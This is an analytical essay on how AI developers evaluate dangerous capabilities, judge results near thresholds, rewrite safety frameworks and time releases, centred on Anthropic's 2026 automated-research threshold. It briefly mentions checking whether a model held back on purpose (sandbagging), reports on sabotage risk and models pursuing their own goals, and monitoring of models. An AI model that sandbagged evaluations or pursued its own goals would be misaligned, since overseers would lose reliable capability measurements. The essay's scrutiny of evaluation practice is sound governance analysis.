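If testing fell short for lack of time, the testers should be able to list what they left out, and the score should rise when the same team finishes the work after release. But a lack of time doesn't necessarily excuse the company, because it sets its own release date. A tester may do an honest job in four days even if the executive who allowed only four days was not acting honestly. The Financial Times report is more about the executive's decision than the tester's work.

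If a company's weak test results come from a lack of skill, they should be weak on every kind of task. Lack of skill is a poor explanation if the company struggles to get good results on dangerous tasks but gets excellent ones from the same model on the coding tests in its launch announcement. It is a good explanation if outsiders with the same access do no better. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. Honest testers can therefore miss a great deal when methods are new.

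A company that lacks the will to test well cuts corners selectively. It puts less effort into the tests that could trip a trigger, skips easy and well-known improvements, or refuses an outside tester's suggestion without giving a reason. AI Lab Watch reports that Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at AI research tasks, because anyone could easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten, but later gave them one. That change lowers scores and is very easy to reverse, so it deserves an explanation, though a single change is weak evidence of motive. Meta's case is evidence against a lack of will, because its model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities even with better elicitation, so Meta gained little by testing it badly. Google DeepMind's correction from 0.15 to 0.72 is also evidence against it, since a company hiding an ability would have left the lower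 number alone.

Outsiders could sort more cases this way if they had the raw transcripts, the token caps, the hours spent on each test, and the dates when staff asked for more time. Some of this is already possible. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR about whether the results might be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers raised METR's confidence in the measurements. METR also had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be holding back on purpose.

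## Choosing tests and interpreting results near the line

Even when a developer has tested its model thoroughly and kept every transcript, someone at the company still has to decide from the scores whether the model is above or below the trigger. That person chooses which tests count, how many the model must pass, what to compare it with and how to treat a near miss. Those choices can settle the finding before anyone runs a test.

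### How many passes count

Suppose a developer runs five independent tests of one dangerous ability, and a model has a 0.8 probability of passing each one, where "passing" means succeeding at the dangerous task. If the developer's rule requires all five passes, the model trips the trigger with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one pass is enough, the model avoids the trigger only by failing all five, so the same model on the same tests trips it with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%.

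The next table adds a weak model, which passes each test only 20% of the time, and the rules in between.

| Passes required, out of five | Chance that the strong model trips the trigger | Chance that the weak model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 67% |
| 2 | 99% | 26% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring all five passes misses the strong model two times in three, and requiring only one flags the weak model just as often. Requiring three makes the fewest mistakes here, but the best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer that considers only the harm to itself will want to require more passes than the public would.

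Real tests overlap, because a model good at one hacking task is usually good at others. If five tests were so alike that a model passed either all or none, every rule would trip the trigger 80% of the time. The rule matters most when the tests measure different things, which is what a careful developer wants.

A developer can also change the list of tests. Suppose it adds a sixth, harder test that the strong model passes 30% of the time, and the trigger still requires passing every test. The chance of tripping the trigger drops from 33% to about 10%, even though the developer appears to be testing more. If passing any one test were enough to trip the trigger, adding the sixth could only raise the chance.

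Leading developers mostly decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by weighing all the evidence together. This method also uses a decision rule, but the rule is unwritten, so the people judging can choose it after they see the scores.

### Baselines, proxies, surveys and rounding

Many triggers are comparisons, so the result depends on the choice of baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices relative to the tools of 2021. The same model might add almost nothing compared with today's best rival chatbot. The baseline also matters for triggers about the pace of progress. If a company's models now improve at 1.9 units a year, they are improving 2.1 times as fast as in a period when the rate was 0.9, but 1.6 times as fast as in a period when it was 1.2.

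A substitute task, or proxy, that is too easy trips the trigger before the real danger arrives, and one that is too hard trips it late. When tests can't settle the question, developers survey experts, and the wording of the survey can strongly affect the result. If the lowest available answer is "under 50%", a person who puts the chance at 1% and a person who puts it at 45% tick the same box. Rounding matters least in principle, but it can still decide whether a model crosses a threshold of 2, because a speed-up of 1.97 is below 2 when reported to two decimal places and equal to 2.0 when rounded to one.

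In 2026 all four choices affected Anthropic's decisions about one trigger, its threshold for automated research.

### February: how Anthropic ruled out Claude Opus 4.6

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out five kinds of evidence on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

Two of the tests no longer ruled anything out. One is an internal set of tasks in which the model has to improve machine-learning code and train smaller models. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of it. The other contains scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers have worked on. Its designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model being the equal of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule this out, though the score doesn't show that the model could do the job.

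Two more pieces of evidence were weak. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 hardest problems in a public software test, but that test measures little of what research requires. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

The fifth was a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It reported that none believed the model met the threshold. Staff said the model could not manage itself through a vague, week-long task and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it increased their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work done.

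Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. The model's score of 0.613 might have been enough to trip the trigger under a rule that let any one test do so, but the company gave more weight to staff opinion. This can be reasonable, because people who use a model on real projects see failures that a short test misses. However, it also meant that the decision about a dangerous capability depended on survey responses from 16 of the company's own employees.

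### METR's criticism of the February finding

METR examined the argument that spring with access to unpublished material, including the survey questions. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, its reviewers concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. (R&D is research and development.)

METR had two serious objections to the survey. The lowest answer option was a chance of under 50%, and people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as METR had found in its earlier trials with software developers. METR particularly doubted that staff could say what a model they had hardly used could do with better tools.

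METR was also uneasy about the follow-up. Anthropic contacted the five of the 16 who had at first given a higher answer than "under 50%" to clarify their answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some of them probably had misread the question, but Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers, so it would not have caught any mistakes that understated the danger. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

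Even then, one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted that person as a "no" because the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review, since fifteen people had answered and one had not. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Anthropic named the safety level in the survey's title and told staff at the start that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. A label above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR classed these as minor issues, along with the small sample.

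Its other serious objection was that showing a model cannot fully automate AI research does not rule out a dramatic speed-up. Models could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction, and progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a risky field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. So the February finding was probably right, but the survey had little power to detect an error, because it could have produced the same reassuring answers for a model much closer to the line.

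### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic changed the threshold's wording before publishing its next report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, under the policy in force since July, either of two conditions meets the threshold. One is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is that the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years at the baseline pace.

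Under the second route, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. The doubling can be either observed or expected.

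Doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers must find better methods perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. They also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster speeds up discovery by a smaller factor. On Cotra's simple assumption that experiments and labour matter about equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' effective speed. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers must work about 4 to 9 times as fast to double overall progress. Sustaining that pace as the easy ideas run out requires them to work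 faster still, perhaps 10 times as fast.

The same arithmetic in reverse implies that doubling researchers' speed would raise the overall pace by only 20% to 30%. The typical respondent to the February survey already reported a doubling of output, so on that measure Anthropic might have reached the line five months before the new policy took effect. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, based on Anthropic's staff merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, that would not show that overall progress had doubled.

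Productivity surveys are also ambiguous. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from a later model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that this could mean the AI was as valuable to the company as having staff do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a gain of that kind very unlikely.

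Measuring overall progress makes sense for this threshold, because the danger is that models improve faster than people can make them safe. This measure also trips the threshold later than the alternative, so a developer could choose it for either reason.

### August: less than a factor of two

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which covers models up to 15 July, says leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" and concludes that the company had not met the threshold. By then, Anthropic's clearest tests no longer showed gains in ability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

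Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, though it thought its models had become a key factor in the faster trends since. The cause matters because one of the policy's baselines is the fastest extended progress made without significant AI help. If people and computing power produced the 2025 speedup, that year belongs in the baseline, which makes a doubling harder to reach. If AI produced much of it, the baseline should be lower and the company was closer to the threshold.

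METR, which had seen the private version of the report, published its findings on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Zinner, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, because the figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not.

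"Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but readers of the public version could not tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. A baseline only 1.5% lower would have raised 1.97 to 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. At 1.97, the decision depended almost entirely on how Anthropic explained the 2025 speed-up and whether it treated the doubtful case as a crossing.

### October: an estimate of 1.9

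On the same day, the organisation published a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main published estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR also thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and collects earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

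| Estimate of the speed-up | Source |
|---|---|
| Progress "relatively steady", low confidence | Anthropic, February report |
| Less than 2 | Anthropic, public August report |
| 1.97 | METR, from figures in the private August report |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card, late September |
| About 1.7 | Anthropic, system card for a Haiku model |
| About 1.9 (1.3 to 3) | METR, October assessment |

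The estimates don't rise smoothly, partly because they use different methods. They also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

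Suppose METR's interval is a conventional 90% or 95% one and the error is equally likely to go either way in proportional terms. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 40%. Under a rule-in standard that requires a crossing to be more likely than not, Anthropic would be below the line. Under a rule-out standard it would be past it, since a 40% chance is nowhere near an exclusion. (METR's baseline is also not quite the one in Anthropic's policy, so even a perfect estimate might not settle the matter.)

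People who read the same assessment disagreed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together.

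### November: three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic also revised its account of the threshold in the prospectus for its share sale. In the first version, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research "until after it has occurred".

On 2 November Anthropic added that this had already happened, and that it had "in the past not identified" an acceleration in time. It also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, based on internal measurements and its expectations for the next models. It added that it had not designated any current model as past it.

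On 10 November Anthropic removed that last statement and wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, is dated one day earlier. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model, while the determination is about where the company's research is heading, which the policy allows Anthropic to consider.

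There is a good reason to let a company rely on expected acceleration. A company measures progress from models it has already built, so by the time a faster trend is clear, the research behind it is months old. If the company waited for proof, its safeguards would come after the period they were meant to cover. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a score, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

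### Motivated caution or honest uncertainty

This history could mean that Anthropic was cautious about declaring a crossing because it did not want one, or that the evidence was unclear and the company changed its mind when the evidence changed.

The survey is the best support for the first reading. Its answer scale, the label above the key question, the selective follow-up and the miscounted reply could all make the model look less capable. In August, Anthropic published "less than a factor of 2" when its private figures implied 1.97. Confidentiality might explain why it left out the figure, since Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could help competitors. Uncertainty does not explain it, because Anthropic could have published the figure and said how little it trusted it. Karnofsky's admission that staff felt pressure to declare models below their triggers also fits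 the first reading, though it concerned more demanding triggers than the entry-level one Anthropic ruled out in February.

The pattern is limited evidence, because METR was looking for weaknesses in a reassuring argument and so was likely to find mistakes that made the model look safer. Anthropic also published facts that hurt its case and that it could have left out, including the 0.613 figure and the five respondents who first gave higher answers.

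Support for the second reading comes mainly from people with less to gain. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models. Most of its relevant researchers shared Anthropic's view of where things stood in July. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People without Anthropic's motives were therefore underestimating the pace too. Based on METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these abilities are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

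The timing of the November determination is harder to interpret. Tripping this trigger had become less of a burden since Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. The company now plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for threats from staff and models, strengthen its security research and tests of its safeguards, and report on its progress. Declaring a crossing once the burden is light fits the payoff model. However, the burden had already fallen by August, when Anthropic still put itself below the line, so it can't explain the change alone.

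The share sale also gave Anthropic reasons to declare the crossing. Investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus. A prospectus also advertises the company, as sceptics mentioned in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 2 November version, would point out. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, so telling investors that research is accelerating also signals that the plan is working. The finding also supported the call that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in September for the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

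The evidence for a tilt is therefore strongest in February, when METR could inspect the survey question by question. By the autumn, honest uncertainty explains most of Anthropic's conclusions, but not why it published so little of the August figure. The November change is the hardest to judge because the company moved from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days without explaining why. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not describe publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had new data or had reinterpreted existing data.

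## Rewriting thresholds and the safeguards they require

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, using wording that was only four months old. Developers write their own frameworks, so they can change the rules as well as the tests. A developer can change the trigger, for example by requiring that a model be able to replace a leading weapons scientist when being able to coach a novice used to be enough. It can keep the trigger but reduce what it must do when a model trips it. Or it can change the conditions under which the trigger or the obligation lapses, usually by allowing itself to relax a rule if a competitor ignores it.

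In the payoff model, a higher trigger lowers p, the chance that the AI model has passed it, and a lighter obligation lowers C, the cost of complying. A clause about competitors makes C depend on what they do. Any of these changes can also be a sensible correction, since the first frameworks described dangers nobody had yet seen.

### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, after a review of the first year found four small lapses. For instance, Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and had not designed its tests in one area to keep the safety margin the policy required. The new version extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the short deadline made teams hurry and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. Anthropic also demoted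 a trigger for models that can copy themselves and keep running unaided to a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing but not stronger safeguards. The new version also added Anthropic's first trigger for automated AI research.

The new version mostly described what safeguards should achieve instead of listing them. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique from that month, accepted that it is hard to fix exact measures in advance, but objected that such a policy fails the "LeCun test". (The test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk, asks whether the policy would be enough if a sceptical company adopted it.)

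Anthropic's safety levels are numbered sets of safeguards. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models that needed the level below. Its reason was that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Two months later it applied level 3 for the first time, when the old promise would have required it to have tests for level 4 ready. The March update also added a trigger for models that could help state weapons programmes.

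The most awkwardly timed change came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the level 3 security standard. The older text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard covers. The newer one excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", and its definition of sophisticated insiders includes anyone who has access to systems that process the model's weights or can request it temporarily. The standard still covers an employee without such access, but not a disgruntled engineer who has it. All of Anthropic's models were then at level 2, and the company activated level 3 before the end of the month, so it relaxed the standard at most 17 days before it first had to meet it.

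Anthropic described the change as minor. It argued that level 3 guards against large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that such misuse is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The claim about likelihood may be right, but one employee who copied the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model at once, and nobody could recall it.

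### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Previously, it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The revision also cut the number of risk levels from four to two, High and Critical.

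OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through its rules on how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. As a result, no level of persuasive ability can trip a trigger.

The new framework also has a clause about competitors. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival did so without comparable safeguards, announce that it is adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than Fortune's description suggests, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

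*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critique, objected that the document was too vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models. The second gap became urgent in August 2026, when Astra approached the Critical trigger for hacking. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI then began rewriting the framework again. OpenAI declared Astra Critical before the new text was finished.

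Google DeepMind has mostly added triggers when revising its framework. In September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, and in April 2026 it added the lower tier of "tracked" capabilities. It also has less need to loosen its obligations, because its security levels are only recommendations.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's revision of 24 February 2026 is the most disputed. The table compares the last version before it with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which is now in force.

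| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "we will pause training until" the security standard is in place | "we would strongly consider pausing" |
| Security against state hackers | "At minimum", level 4 security once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | A recommendation to the industry that "we cannot commit to following" alone |
| Automated research | Two triggers: doing an entry-level researcher's job, and dramatic acceleration | One trigger: replacing all researchers, or dramatic acceleration |
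| Doubtful cases | Act "as though the model has surpassed" the threshold | The research threshold is met "if we determine" that it is |

Under its old promise to pause, Anthropic would compare a model in training with the one that had required level 3 security, and stop training if the new model was at least as capable and that security was not ready. If temporary measures failed for a released model, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. People still disagree about how firm this promise was, partly because, as Williams and Freund point out, another clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones.

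On security, Anthropic cited the think tank RAND, which has a five-step scale for protecting model weights. RAND considers the top step "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. But the minimum in Anthropic's old policy corresponded to the fourth step, so the citation doesn't show that the minimum was unachievable. It is still relevant because Anthropic had warned in that policy that a higher standard might prove necessary.

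The timing of the change to the research triggers looks bad for Anthropic, which removed the entry-level researcher trigger two weeks after its difficult call on Claude Opus 4.6. But that trigger's requirements were fairly light. Anthropic would have needed level 3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. It had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February anyway. The change reduced Anthropic's obligations more at the upper trigger, where the old policy required protection from state hackers and the new one does not.

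The change in the last row of the table has received less attention. Version 2.2 used a rule-out standard, while the current policy uses a rule-in standard for the research threshold. That is why an estimate of 1.97 could leave the company below the threshold in August.

Version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with a commitment to keep assessing hacking ability. Williams and Freund found no explanation for either removal.

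### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The 2024 version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would also have to admit the overall danger and press the US government to act.

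Before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them in certain circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the research threshold, it will delay its own work until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay its work.

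Neither promise to delay is likely to apply in a close race, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and one careless or secretive competitor would be enough to rule out strong evidence about them all. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race. The older clause gave Anthropic a way out in that case, but it at least required the company to announce that it was using it.

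### The research threshold since February

Version 3.0 defined the research threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall pace of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified the overall pace, which was the harder test to meet. It was also the more natural reading, because the 2024 policy had measured acceleration by the growth in models' effective computing power (raw power multiplied by gains in efficiency).

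In July Anthropic decided that its threshold is not met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without help from AI, and AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might continue instead of speeding up. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway improvement. However, the new wording took effect on 8 July, one week before the date to which METR's factor of 1.97 applies. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would have met the threshold under the April wording.

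Other changes since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped giving unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees. In May it revised the trigger for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The trigger now covers a model that could substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and if a model meets it, Anthropic must extend existing protections to more uses. In version 2.2, Anthropic had expected a comparable trigger to require level 4 protections.

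### The case for and against revision

Anthropic first defended version 3.0 by arguing that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its biology tests could not show that the risk was low or that it was high, and longer studies did not help much because stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but thresholds are a poor way to do that if a company can't tell whether it has crossed them. Anthropic also argued that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company acting alone. It could have defined them so loosely that compliance was easy, but said this would betray the spirit of the policy.

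The pressure Karnofsky described also matters, because it made an honest finding expensive. The payoff model shows how a weaker rule might help. Suppose lighter safeguards cost 50 instead of 400 and prevent only 30% of the harm. The developer then gains 0.24 × (100 + 30 − 50), or about 19, from finding a crossing. This is more than the test's cost of 5, so the developer tests. Counting harm to outsiders, society gains 0.24 × (330 − 50), or 67. Under the strict rule, the developer would skip the test and society would gain nothing, although society would gain 168 if the developer obeyed.

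The revision was therefore an improvement if Anthropic would have dodged the costly triggers in its old policy, but it gave up real protection if Anthropic would have honoured them. Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely anyway, which is one reason their initially rather negative view of version 3.0 softened. They concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that the company would break.

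Critics reply that companies make such promises for the times when keeping them is hard, and that a rule does not constrain a company that can rewrite it as soon as it starts to bind. Anthropic's own leaders and board can change its policy, and the company may now publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Only the fear of embarrassment discourages revisions, and that fear weakens with each one. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

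In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the matter as one of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in a second post. Anthropic would partly agree, since its new roadmap of safety goals is openly non-binding. Williams and Freund add that many people thought the old pause promise was firmer than it was, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

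### Telling learning from evasion

Four questions help distinguish a company that rewrites a threshold because it has learned something from one that wants to escape a rule: who benefits from the change, how near the trigger was, whether the company published its reasons, and whether it tightened anything at the same time.

| Revision | Who benefits | How near the trigger was | Reasons published | Anything tightened |
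|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mostly OpenAI | Hard to tell from outside | Yes | No new triggers, but five risks listed for study |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic | At most 17 days before level 3 applied | Yes, briefly | No |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Mostly Anthropic | Two weeks after a difficult call on the lower research trigger | At length, with gaps | Regular risk reports, some outside review |
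| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Mostly Anthropic | One week before METR's 1.97 | Yes | A duty to disclose that redactions exist |

None of these questions is decisive alone. Correcting a rule that was too strict also benefits the company, and a company learns most about a trigger when it gets close to one. Published reasons, which California now requires for material changes, can be excuses. Tightening a rule means little if the new duty is easy to meet. For example, Anthropic had already disclosed the redactions in its last risk report before it had a duty to do so.

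The answers are least favourable to version 2.2, even though it changed only a footnote. The change helped the company, came just before the standard applied and tightened nothing. Knowing whether Anthropic's security already met the older wording that May would settle the matter. Version 3.0 gave up far more, but Anthropic explained it at length and took on new reporting duties. The July rewording is harder to call evasion, because four months later Anthropic declared that it had met the reworded threshold.

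A company can also remove much of the suspicion by using the old rule to judge the model it already has and applying the new rule only to later models. OpenAI did this with Astra, and Anthropic did it with Opus 4.6, though METR found the reasoning inadequate. In August, Anthropic judged its July models under wording that was a week old on the date the report covered. It could also have given the result under the April wording.

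## Timing and scoping releases

A developer can avoid an obligation without changing its tests or thresholds, because an event triggers every obligation. The event may be a training run, the first use of a model inside the company, a public release, or the launch of a model that counts as new. The developer decides when most of these events happen and often what to call them. Postponing or renaming an event delays the safeguards without making the model any less dangerous.

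### Which event counts

OpenAI requires most safeguards for a High model at release, but requires those for a Critical model during development. Delaying a release therefore postpones much of the burden of safeguards for a High model, but none of it for a Critical one. This timing makes sense if the danger from a High model comes from outsiders, who cannot misuse it until they have access.

Most other rules tie their requirements to a model's release. Google DeepMind promised in September 2025 to assess the risks of a new frontier model at its "first external deployment", according to METR's comparison of frameworks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must finish a full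 assessment before putting a model on the market.

### When a changed model needs new tests

Developers update their models often, so each framework needs a rule for when a changed model requires new tests. The rules below come from METR's comparison, except for Anthropic's current rule.

| Developer or code | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Fourfold growth in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements |
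| Anthropic, now | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any public model it finds "significantly more capable" |
| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover |
| Google DeepMind | "Meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance |
| Microsoft | A first check at least every six months |
| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner if performance grows sixfold |
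| EU code of practice | An updated report every six months on a company's most capable models |

Rules that require testing after a fixed period, such as six months, are the hardest to dodge because nobody can dispute how much time has passed. Rules based on capability are circular because a developer has to test a model to learn whether it needs testing, so a weak initial check can prevent a more rigorous one. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, presumes its model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on public benchmarks than an outside model judged definitively below that threshold. If the other company elicited its model's capabilities poorly, G42 may wrongly presume that its own model is below the threshold.

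Whether an update triggers a full assessment also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Anthropic's old rule set the threshold at four times the effective computing power of the last fully assessed model. If each update tripled effective computing power, the second would reach nine times that of the assessed model and require a new assessment. If the rule had compared each update with the one before it, no update would have reached the threshold.

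Under its current policy, Anthropic compares a new public model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. Each new system card therefore raises the capability level that the next model must exceed to require a separate analysis, and a series of small increases might never require one. The loss of scrutiny is limited because the system cards contain some analysis and a full risk report must follow within six months.

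### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental without a safety report. Anyone could use the model for free. Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a report because the release was experimental, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

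In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) noted that Google said its new model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a six-page version about three weeks after the release and a longer one in late June. According to Fortune, Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

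That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in which PauseAI (2025) argued that the label did not cancel Google's obligations. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Under that definition, the label would not have affected whether the release counted as deployment.

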